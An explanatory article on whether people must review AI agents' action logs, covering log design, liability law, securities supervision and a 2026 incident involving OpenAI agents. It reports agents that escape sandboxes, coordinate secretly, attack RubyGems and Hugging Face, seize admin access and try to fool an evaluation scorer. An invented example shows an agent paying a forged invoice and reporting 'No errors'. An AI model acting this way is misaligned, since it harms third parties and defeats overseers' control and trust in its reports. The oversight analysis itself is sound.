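# Human Duties to Review the Action Logs of AI Agents

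## What an agent's log is, and how a duty to read it can arise

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills, with little human direction. Most agents leave an action log, a stored record of what they did. People at the organisation that runs the agent can usually open the log, but most of the time nobody does. An agent can produce records faster than anyone can read them, and much of its appeal is that nobody has to watch it. When an unread log turns out to contain a mistake that caused financial or more serious harm, people ask whether anyone had a duty to read it and who is liable. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that few AI liability cases have reached the courts so far, so the answers must come largely from older rules about employees, business records and professional care.

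### The contents of a log

An agent acts by calling tools, which are outside programs such as an email account or a bank's payment system. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on the design of agent software, proposes a log that records every call with its time, parameters (the details the agent filled in, such as an amount) and any error, and links the call to the request behind it. The design also keeps the agent's reasoning so that a reader can find out why it acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds to this list the plans the agent rejected and the influence of the information it looked up.

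The log below is an invention. A small company has told its agent to pay the week's supplier invoices.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Task from the finance manager: pay all supplier invoices due this week, up to £10,000 each |
| 09:02:14 | Search inbox for invoices. Result: 3 found |
| 09:02:31 | Open invoice from Marlow Print, £640. Result: bank account matches supplier register |
| 09:02:33 | Pay Marlow Print £640. Result: bank accepts |
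| 09:02:40 | Open invoice from Harlow Packaging, £8,200. Result: bank account differs from supplier register |
| 09:02:44 | Reasoning: "The invoice is newer than the register, so the supplier has probably changed banks. I will update the register and pay." |
| 09:02:46 | Change Harlow Packaging's account number in register. Result: saved |
| 09:02:49 | Pay Harlow Packaging £8,200. Result: bank accepts |
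| 09:03:05 | Open and pay invoice from Teale Couriers, £215; account matches register. Result: bank accepts |
| 09:03:10 | Message to finance manager: "Paid 3 invoices. No errors." |

A fraudster had forged the Harlow invoice, and the £8,200 is now in the fraudster's account. The supplier register, which other staff rely on, now holds the wrong account number. The log is complete and accurate, and anyone who knows about invoice fraud would question the entry at 09:02:40. But every tool call succeeded, so software that searched only for failed actions would flag none of the ten lines. The closing message also hides the fraud. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this problem compression: the user gets a concise result after the agent has taken many steps, and the summary can conceal the decisive one.

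### Keeping, opening, reading and acting

A company can keep a log without giving anyone access to it, give people access without anyone reading it, or have it read by someone with no power to act on it. Security standards treat at least some of these as separate tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* reproduces part of it for the federal programme that approves cloud services. Control AU-12 covers generating records, and a company could satisfy it for years without reading any of them. A separate control, AU-6, tells the organisation to review and analyse the records for signs of unusual activity, at a frequency it sets for itself, and to report the findings to named people or roles.

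Responsibility for keeping the log may be divided. Under the scheme in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the agent's developer builds the logging. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, adapts the logging to its own setting, protects the records from tampering and sets up automatic alerts for records that need attention. Opening the log also carries a risk, and the same report cites Google's guidance that logs can contain sensitive material from users and tools and so need protection. This is a good reason for a company to give few people access, but it also means fewer people could notice a mistake.

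To review a log effectively, a person needs access, time, enough knowledge to recognise errors, and the authority to act on them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that auditing a log for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened. A reader who did not know what the supplier register was for could go through all ten entries and find nothing wrong. Even a reader who spots the mismatch may be unable to stop the payment. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that oversight is meaningful only when the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm.

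Public documents about agents describe records far more often than that power to intervene. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 research papers and technical, security and governance documents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but the placement of checkpoints, where a person or a rule can halt the agent, was clear in only 6, and a means of recovering from a bad action in 2. They deliberately chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. The counts therefore show what an outsider can find out, which may differ from how well the agents are controlled in practice.

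### Four kinds of review

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. People exercise control before or during an action to prevent failure. Oversight is meant to detect and repair failures, and much of it happens after the action. Approval and live monitoring are mostly forms of control, while after-the-fact review and sampled review are oversight.

Approval is a person's consent to an action before the agent carries it out. It could have saved the £8,200, depending on what the request showed. A busy manager would probably click yes on "Pay Harlow Packaging £8,200?" because it names a real supplier and a plausible sum. A prompt that mentioned the change of bank account would have had a much better chance of stopping the payment. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a checkpoint after payment "records consent too late", and they warn that constant requests produce habituation and fatigue.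 *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly notes that repeated approval in permission systems may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Live monitoring means watching an agent's activity as it happens, with the power to stop it. Nine seconds passed between the mismatch and the payment. Someone watching the screen might have stopped the payment in time, but companies don't pay clerks to watch the processing of three invoices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of people who use software agents, found that developers rarely monitored their agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They did review the results afterwards, much as they would review a colleague's code.

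After-the-fact review means reading the log once the actions are complete. It could not have prevented the payment, but if someone had read the log that afternoon, the company could have asked its bank to try to recall the money and corrected the register before anyone else used it. Each day of delay makes a recall less likely to work.

In sampled review, the reviewer reads a share of the records, selected at random or by risk. If the company reads a random 5% of its payments, the Harlow payment has a one-in-twenty chance of being selected. If the fraudster sends twelve such invoices over a year, the chance that at least one is selected is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover a repeated fault, but it will probably miss a single bad payment. A risk-based rule that selected every payment following a change of bank details would have included the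 Harlow payment, but it would miss any risks its designer had not thought of.

### Where a duty to read can come from

The *Restatement of Torts* is an influential summary of American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract. It says that realising someone else needs your help does not in itself oblige you to give it, so a duty to review records needs some further source.

The plainest source of a duty to read an agent's log is a statute or a regulator's rule. Such rules can require logging without requiring anyone to read the log. The European AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically, but whether a person must then read the records is a separate question. A contract can also create the duty. A customer might require the company to check its agent's payments every week, and could sue for breach if the company did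 not. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, describes two sources of liability for AI harm in English law: responsibilities that a party takes on voluntarily, as in a contract, and liability that the law imposes whether or not the party agreed to it.

Inside an organisation, the duty may be part of someone's job. Tarleton State University's *AU-6*, a policy based on the security control of the same name, makes the custodians of its information systems responsible for routinely reviewing audit logs, as often as the level of risk warrants, and for reporting anything suspicious to the system's owner or the chief information security officer. A custodian who never reviews the logs has failed to do an assigned task, but an internal policy does not settle whether an outsider harmed by that failure could sue.

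A duty can also arise from a voluntary undertaking. Someone who offers to do something that others then rely on may have to do it carefully, even though they had no duty to start. A company that tells its suppliers "our staff check every payment our agent makes" has given them a reason to drop their own checks. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants may use internal AI policies and aspirational public statements in this way, arguing that a stated commitment to best practice was a duty the organisation set for itself and then failed to meet. The resulting advice is to adopt policies that the company actually carries out. The risk also gives companies an awkward incentive to promise nothing, because claimants then have less to quote.

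Where none of these applies, a claimant can still sue for ordinary negligence. Lawfare lists its elements as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. In the invoice case, a claimant would have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, that a careful company would have reviewed the log, that the review would have prevented the loss, and that there was a loss. Causation is harder to prove than it looks. If a careful company would have read its payment logs every Friday, failing to read them did not cause a payment made on Monday morning, although it may have caused a second one the following week. Courts are also more reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss than for injury or damaged property.

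### What an organisation knows

Much of this depends on knowledge, which can be actual, meaning what a person knew, or constructive, meaning what the law treats them as knowing because a reasonable person in their position would have found it out. Someone who hasn't read a log may have constructive knowledge of its contents without actual knowledge. Two American appeal courts have considered a similar question in cases about human employees.

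*Jane Doe individually et al. v. XYC Corporation*, a 2005 New Jersey court judgment given by Weissbard, concerned a company that kept daily files of every website its staff visited. An administrator could isolate one person's visits by entering a code. In early 2000 a network administrator checked an accountant's visits this way, saw pornographic sites and reported them. The administrator's superior told him never to open any employee's logs again. Other staff raised concerns, and in March 2001 a supervisor found a site on the accountant's computer whose name referred to teenagers. Managers told the accountant to stop, and he seemed to. In June 2001 he used his work computer to send secretly taken photographs of his ten-year-old stepdaughter to a child pornography site.

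The court held that the company was able to monitor him, had the right to do so, knew or should have known what he was doing, and had a duty to act. The reports had put the company on notice (courts in later supervision cases would call them red flags), so it had to investigate. Because an investigation would readily have uncovered the rest, the court treated the company as knowing it. An internal policy against monitoring staff was no defence. The court did not settle whether the company's failure to act had caused harm. It held that a jury could find that earlier action would have prevented the transmission, but sent the case back because nobody had yet shown what harm the transmission itself had done to the child.

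The city had no comparable warning in *Jeffrey Allen v. City of Chicago*, which Hamilton (2017) decided for a federal appeal court. Fifty-two current and former police officers wanted overtime pay for off-duty work on their BlackBerry phones. Supervisors knew that officers did some of this work, but not that they were leaving it off their overtime slips. The officers argued that the city could have discovered this by comparing the slips with the phones' call and email records. Hamilton rejected the argument because the test is what an employer should have known through reasonable diligence, and access to records that would have revealed the truth is not enough to meet it.

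The US Department of Labor built on that ruling in *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2020-5* (Stanton, 2020), which told officials that reasonable diligence generally does not require an employer to search records of device use for unreported hours. A footnote adds that such records can be the basis of constructive knowledge where consulting them would be practical. That exception could matter a good deal for agents, because software may take a few seconds to make a comparison that would take a clerk a week.

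Another reason for caution in applying the overtime cases to agent logs is that the Chicago officers had a working procedure for reporting their hours and did not use it. A supplier or customer whom an agent harms has no such procedure for reporting the harm, and the agent's own report may list no errors.

### Liability for the agent and liability for poor supervision

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship. If a delivery driver carelessly injures a pedestrian while making deliveries, the driver's employer normally has to pay, however well it trained and supervised the driver. Liability for failure to supervise is liability for one's own carelessness in overseeing someone else. The claim against XYC was for failure to supervise, and it required proof of what the company knew and failed to do.

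The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on AI harms under English law in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. The taskforce also concluded that an organisation with a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable when an AI causes the harm the organisation had to guard against, even if the organisation was not careless in using the AI. The statement does not bind courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it.

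Legal writers disagree about how well existing law deals with harm done by AI agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI "agent" is not an agent in the legal sense, because legal agency requires consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons, and warns of a gap that lets companies escape responsibility. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing tort law mostly copes and needs only targeted changes. Without vicarious liability, a claimant cannot simply attribute the agent's mistake to the company and often has to find a human failure, such as leaving the log unread. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposed framework for such lawsuits, has the court examine the agent's messages and any approvals, and counts negligent monitoring as a possible fault, so a log that nobody read at the time can become the main evidence against the people who could have read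 it.

### Three people with access to the same log

Suppose three people at the invoice company can open the log: an engineer, an outside auditor and the finance manager who owns the agent.

The manager gave the agent its task and can lower its payment limit or switch it off. If her job includes reviewing its work, the duty comes from that assignment. If no one gave her that job, a claimant in negligence would still point to her control over the agent as the basis for a duty. She actually knew only the agent's message, "Paid 3 invoices. No errors." Whether she had constructive knowledge of the mismatch depends on whether a reasonable finance manager would have investigated further. Earlier forged invoices at the company, or an email to her from the register about the new account number, would count against her.

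The engineer has read access because he maintains the server. He has no authority over payments, and nobody has asked him to check them, so none of the sources of a duty obviously applies to him. But if he opens the log to fix a fault and notices the entry at 09:02:44, he has actual knowledge of it. A company rule may then oblige him to report it, as XYC's policy obliged any employee who discovered misuse of the internet. If he tells no one, it is less clear whether his knowledge counts as the company's, because Weissbard attributed knowledge to XYC through its supervisors and managers.

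The auditor's duty comes from her contract, which requires her to read a random 5% of payments each quarter. If the Harlow payment is not in the sample, she has not breached the contract by leaving it unread, though her client may complain that a competent auditor would have advised adding every change of bank details to the sample. If it is in the sample and she approves it, the client may complain that she read it carelessly. Her review takes place weeks after the money has gone, and she cannot stop the agent herself. She can report the payment to the manager. Once warned, the manager will find it much harder to claim that she could not have known.

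## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, May to July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at the time. It kept records of what they did, and some of its employees had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in, but the company did not find out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

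OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that OpenAI intended to keep off the open internet and apart from the other agents. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards used in its customers' models to measure the models' full ability. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI explained in a technical report on 26 August that most of what followed arose from 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

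In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that broke the rules by exchanging messages, including the 700 that joined the attack. The investigators came from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to records on its premises. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

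### What people could see in May

The maintainers of RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, were the first to notice OpenAI's agents misbehaving, but they did not know whose agents these were. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, the agents began uploading malicious packages on 5 May and added more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. The maintainers closed new sign-ups for four days. The agents used the packages to collect publicly available documents from British local government websites. They also tried to steal users' access keys, though the RubyGems team found no evidence that they succeeded. After sign-ups reopened, the agents published another 88 packages up to 18 June, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*.

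The link to OpenAI became public only in September, when the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit, published an analysis. Some of the evidence had already been publicly visible, as hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. OpenAI then confirmed, "based on our review", that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet.

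Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible explanations for the months of silence. Either OpenAI still could not trace the attack in its old logs, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it had traced the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, in The Straits Times, reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role from the Nightingale Collective. This account favours the first explanation. If they are right, OpenAI had failed to find the attack even though it had by then searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour as part of its own investigation.

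Also in September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face itself as early as 13 May. They had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like a search for a way in, but saw no sign that the agents found one. OpenAI had disclosed part of this in August, when it reported that an agent looking for a missing file had used a Hugging Face access token already exposed on the internet. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

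Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board the agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet where OpenAI had forbidden it. The training and testing continued. OpenAI did not identify the team in its technical report or explain whom, if anyone, the team told.

### An alert on 27 June and an outage on 4 July

On Saturday 27 June a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI that something inside its research network was scanning other machines for open connections. Responders traced the scanning to agents in an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were also using an internal software service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

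ExploitGym sets agents hacking tasks, so an agent that scans a network during a test may appear to be doing its assigned work. But the agents had taken administrator control of the same internal service the evening before. The responders evidently missed this, and OpenAI did not discover it for another eight days.

Responders discovered the breach because the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. While investigating the outage on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the service offline, saved a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI built a replacement, blocked the weakness the agents had exploited and reported it to the software's developer. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that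 OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But the 27 June responders had known about the board for more than a week, and the internal team had seen an agent use it in May. The people handling the outage treated it as a break-in through a software flaw and repaired the flaw competently. Nobody seems to have asked them to consider why agents in supposedly separate sandboxes were working together.

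### Two companies investigating the same attack

The rest of July is easiest to follow by comparing what the staff of each company knew.

| July | The agents | OpenAI's staff | Hugging Face's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Reach the internet and resume messaging | Unaware | Not yet affected |
| 10 | Find and share exposed Hugging Face credentials | Unaware | Unaware |
| 11–13 | Run commands on 41 production servers; copy four private code repositories | Unaware | Detect the intrusion early in the week of the 13th |
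| 16 | | Learn of a breach at Hugging Face | Disclose the breach; do not know whose AI was behind it |
| 17 | | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 | Take administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Receive an alert and begin stopping the runs | |
| 20 | | Find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and make contact | Recognise the credentials as stolen ones |
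| 21 | | Announce that OpenAI's agents were responsible | |

For several days, Hugging Face had a detailed record of an attack but did not know who was responsible, and no one at OpenAI was reading the records that identified the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company did not know which model the attacker had used. Willison pointed out that OpenAI learned the answer when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

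The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, and took root control of an underlying machine. The delay gave the agents time to do much more damage, even though acting on an alert the same afternoon would be a good result in many offices.

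The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the agents did the worst of the damage at Hugging Face on another weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### How long the log would have taken to read

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the company summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each action, enough to read a command and its result and decide whether anything was wrong, reviewing them all would take about 147 hours.

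17,600 × 30 seconds = 528,000 seconds, or about 147 hours

The whole campaign lasted about 108 hours. A reviewer who started at the first action and worked without stopping would have finished about 39 hours after the last one. A reviewer working eight hours a day would have needed more than 18 days.

The work was also very uneven from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July. Reading the log for 11 July would take about 64 hours, so a company would need eight people on eight-hour shifts to keep up, and most of them would have had little to do the day before. Reading one action from each cluster would cut the total reading time to about 52 hours, but Hugging Face sorted the actions into clusters only afterwards.

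Thirty seconds is a guess. An experienced reviewer would pass over many entries in a second or two and puzzle over others for an hour. A larger problem is that the calculation assumes every entry in the log belongs to the attack. OpenAI's reviewers would have had to find the attack among the records of tens of thousands of agents, most of which took no part in it.

Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). At 250 words a minute, one person would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. The investigators had six days on site. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and found that the agents made errors that took some time to catch. They wrote that a similar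 investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its log, and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI could not have had a duty to make people read every log entry, because nobody could have done it. But noticing an attack takes far less work than reconstructing one, and a single revealing entry can be enough to notice it.

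### Whether more reading would have helped

Reviewing logs would have helped most in the evaluations involved in the incident, where nobody was looking at them. OpenAI already used automated monitors, software that reads logs and selects which ones people see. The monitors examined the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in many training runs and in most of the company's internal coding work. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, that it had not run these monitors on the evaluations in the incident.

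Someone reading the agents' logs would not have needed much skill to see the problem. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but the agent then decided to continue because its peers were doing the same. Investigators found only a handful of agents whose reasoning mentioned alerting OpenAI, and none that did so. OpenAI has since estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

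Randomly sampling the logs would probably have revealed the problem once it was widespread, but that may have been too late for Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues say only that the tests involved "tens of thousands" of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that used the message board made up 4%, and a random sample of 50 logs would have had about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. But a few hours after the first message on 8 July, only about 50 agents had found the board, and a sample of the same size would have had about an 8% chance of including one. Reviewers would also have had to search the sampled logs for suspicious passages, since reading all 50 from beginning to end could take months.

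Reading more of the logs would have helped less with the sighting in late May, because the team had already seen the agents breaking the rules. OpenAI lacked a reliable way to pass such observations to someone with the authority to act on them. It has since begun to write rules on which behaviour employees must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Like the engineer at the invoice company, the team's members may have had no duty to look, but they now knew something that the people in charge needed to know. Further reading would still have been useful, because the team saw one agent using the message board, and the other messages on it could have shown whether this was an isolated case.

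The responders on 27 June investigated and identified both the agents and the message board, but they made an error of judgement, apparently because they treated the alert as a single event. If someone had told them about the sighting in May, they would have known that agents had been breaking out of their limits for at least a month. Checking the internal service's list of administrators might also have changed their advice because, according to OpenAI's chronology, the agents had created two administrator accounts there at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC the previous evening. That check would probably have been more useful than spending several days reading the agents' transcripts.

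By 5 July the leaders of the response needed information that their colleagues already had. It is reasonable to expect someone deciding whether to restart a test to ask what other teams have seen the agents do, though not to read the raw logs. It is also reasonable to expect an incident record that collects the answers. OpenAI had saved the compromised service's storage before replacing it, so the agents' earlier messages were probably still available to read during the two days before the tests resumed.

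A lawyer would treat these failures differently. Someone suing over the activity that nobody read would have to show that a careful company would have read it, and OpenAI would cite the 147 hours as part of its defence. That defence would not work for the late-May sighting, because employees had actual knowledge. The dispute would be over whether their knowledge counted as the company's, as the managers' knowledge did in the XYC case. A claimant challenging the advice of 27 June would have to show that careful responders with the same information would have stopped the run, which is harder than showing that the advice turned out to be wrong.

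### OpenAI's concession and the hindsight defence

OpenAI published two versions of its main concession on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the OpenAI summary, the phrase is "should have triggered an earlier response", and the company adds that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated the early signs contributed to the incident. "Could have" concedes only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" is close to the language courts use for negligence and constructive knowledge, though the difference may be an accident of drafting. Neither sentence admits legal liability, but the wording may interest the Alabama attorney general's office, which subpoenaed OpenAI that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

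The hindsight argument has some merit, because people who know that a breach happened can pick out the few records that pointed to it and forget the rest. Alarming behaviour is also normal in a hacking test, and on-call staff could do little testing if they stopped every run that produced an alert. A fair judgement of the 27 June advice would consider how many similar alerts the same staff had handled that month and how many had been harmless. OpenAI's report does not include these figures.

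Critics reply that the signals were strong enough at the time. "Imagine if they caught this behaviour in May," Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the much larger incident in July. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective called the May hacking a "clear warning sign". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the technical report that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The Next Web, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, singled out the report's timeline as interesting because OpenAI had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet.

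The critics' case is weakest for 13 May and strongest for 7 July. On 13 May a few agents made an unsuccessful probe, and predicting a break-in by 700 agents from that would have taken unusual foresight. The decision of 27 June could reasonably have gone either way, given what the responders knew. The restart of testing on 7 July is much harder to excuse. No emergency required it that week, and OpenAI already knew that its agents had taken administrator control of one of the company's own systems. Between them, its employees also knew about the messages and the forbidden internet access.

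If OpenAI had paused for an extra fortnight to look for software flaws, it might only have postponed the breach, because the agents found a new route to the internet within about a day of the restart. It would have had a better chance of preventing the breach if someone had used the time to read the saved messages and work out that the agents were cooperating. The company could then have changed the test or monitored the agents' reasoning as they worked.

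OpenAI also described the incident as "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It is fair to expect less foresight about an unprecedented event, but OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems with malicious packages and tried to steal users' keys two months earlier. That attack was not yet a known case in July, partly because nobody at OpenAI had found it in the logs.

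## Securities firms: sampling staff messages and supervising AI agents

OpenAI chose which of its agents' records to monitor, but American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account, have much less choice about their staff's records. They must have a system for reviewing emails and trades, name the reviewers, and keep proof of the reviews. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, shares enforcement with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes rules for its member firms and can fine them. Both wrote their rules with human staff in mind, but they have spent decades deciding how much reading is enough when nobody can read everything.

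### What Rule 3110 requires

The main rule, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Whether a firm meets this requirement depends on the quality of its system rather than on whether any employee breaks the law. The firm must assign each registered employee to a named supervisor. It must also appoint principals, who are managers FINRA has registered to supervise, and give them the authority to do so. Supervisors may not oversee their own work or report to the people they supervise, unless the firm's size or a manager's seniority makes this unavoidable.

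The firm must review its correspondence with outsiders to identify complaints, instructions and anything involving customers' money or securities. It must also review internal messages on certain regulated subjects. It decides how much more to read based on risk, and FINRA does not set a percentage of messages to review. If the firm sends some correspondence without reviewing it, it must train staff in the procedures, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures. FINRA takes a similar approach to trades. A principal must review all of them, but need not examine each in detail if the firm has a reasonable risk-based system for focusing on the most likely and most serious violations.

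The firm must record who reviewed a message, which message it was, the date, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A principal can delegate some of the reading to junior staff but remains responsible for it. If these provisions applied to an agent's log, a record showing that a manager had opened the file would be very weak evidence that anyone had reviewed it.

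Many firms use software that searches messages for suspicious words. FINRA accepted this in the notice that introduced Rule 3110, which took effect in December 2014. But it made each supervisor "responsible for any deficiency in the system's criteria" that leaves the system unreasonable (quoted in Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules*, 2014). If the finance manager in the invoice example had set up a filter for failed tool calls, it would have flagged nothing. Under FINRA's approach, she would be responsible for choosing that filter.

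### Failure to supervise and the defence to it

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC penalise a firm that has "failed reasonably to supervise" someone under its supervision who breaks securities law. Another provision extends this to individual supervisors, even if they neither took part in the violation nor knew about it. The SEC must show that the supervised person broke the law, but FINRA can enforce Rule 3110 without showing that.

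The Act also provides a two-part defence. The firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The supervisor must also have reasonably carried out their own duties under those procedures, and have had no reasonable cause to believe that people were not complying with them.

This protects supervisors who rely on sampling. A supervisor who carefully reads a sensible 5% of messages and misses a fraud in the other 95% has probably not failed to supervise. The protection ends when the supervisor sees a red flag, a sign of trouble that obliges them to look further. A supervisor who has seen evidence that staff are evading the procedures has reasonable cause to doubt compliance, and can no longer use the sample to justify not investigating.

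### The warning at Salomon Brothers

The SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992) is the best-known account of what a supervisor must do after a warning. Paul Mozer ran the government trading desk at Salomon Brothers, a leading dealer in US government debt. The Treasury barred bids for more than 35% of an auction at a single yield. On 21 February 1991 Mozer bid the maximum for the firm and made two more maximum bids in customers' names without their knowledge. Salomon got 56.7% of the $9 billion issue. Mozer then had a clerk write tickets for fictitious sales to the customers and withhold the usual confirmations from them, so the evidence was in Salomon's own files.

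On 24 April, after a Treasury letter mentioned one of the bids, Mozer admitted that bid to his supervisor, John Meriwether, and said he had never done such a thing before or since. Within a week Meriwether had discussed it with Thomas Strauss, the president, John Gutfreund, the chairman, and Donald Feuerstein, the chief legal officer. Feuerstein told them that the bid was criminal and that they should report it. They left believing that Strauss or Gutfreund would do so, but neither did until August.

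Nobody investigated Mozer either. Meriwether thought his superiors had taken over the matter. Strauss expected Meriwether and Feuerstein to deal with it, Feuerstein expected the government to give instructions after receiving the report, and Gutfreund assumed the others would do whatever was necessary. Mozer submitted another false bid the day after his confession, and one more in May. Outside lawyers reviewed the firm's auctions in July and took about three weeks to find the second February bid and others going back to December 1990.

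The SEC found that the three executives should have had someone question the trading desk's staff and review the documents from the February auction. Those documents would have revealed the second false bid and the fictitious tickets. The chairman had no general duty to read trade tickets, but after Mozer's admission he had to make sure that somebody did. The SEC wrote that even supervisors who have only red flags to go on cannot meet their obligations by relying on "the unverified representations of employees". An agent's closing message that it has paid three invoices with no errors is similarly weak evidence.

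The SEC also required supervisors who deal with a warning together to decide who will do what. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when several groups of employees each knew part of what had happened and nobody was responsible for combining the information.

Gutfreund paid $100,000 and agreed never again to be chairman or chief executive of a securities firm. Strauss paid $75,000 and was suspended for six months, and Meriwether paid $50,000 and was suspended for three. Salomon had already agreed to pay $290 million. All three men settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. The case also gives little guidance on when a faint suspicion becomes a red flag, because the warning was a confession, which is about as strong as a warning can be. The SEC rejected the statutory defence on its first part, finding that Salomon had never had adequate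 procedures.

Feuerstein's case is more relevant to people who only have access to a log. He was not Mozer's manager, and the SEC did not charge him, but it used his case to explain that a supervisor is someone with enough "responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the employee. Legal and compliance staff are not supervisors just because of their jobs. Feuerstein, however, had directed the firm's response to earlier misconduct, and the executives relied on him to do so. Someone in that position has to act or know that others are acting and, if management does nothing, should consider going to the board, resigning or telling the regulators. US authorities have since also penalised a bank's compliance officer personally.

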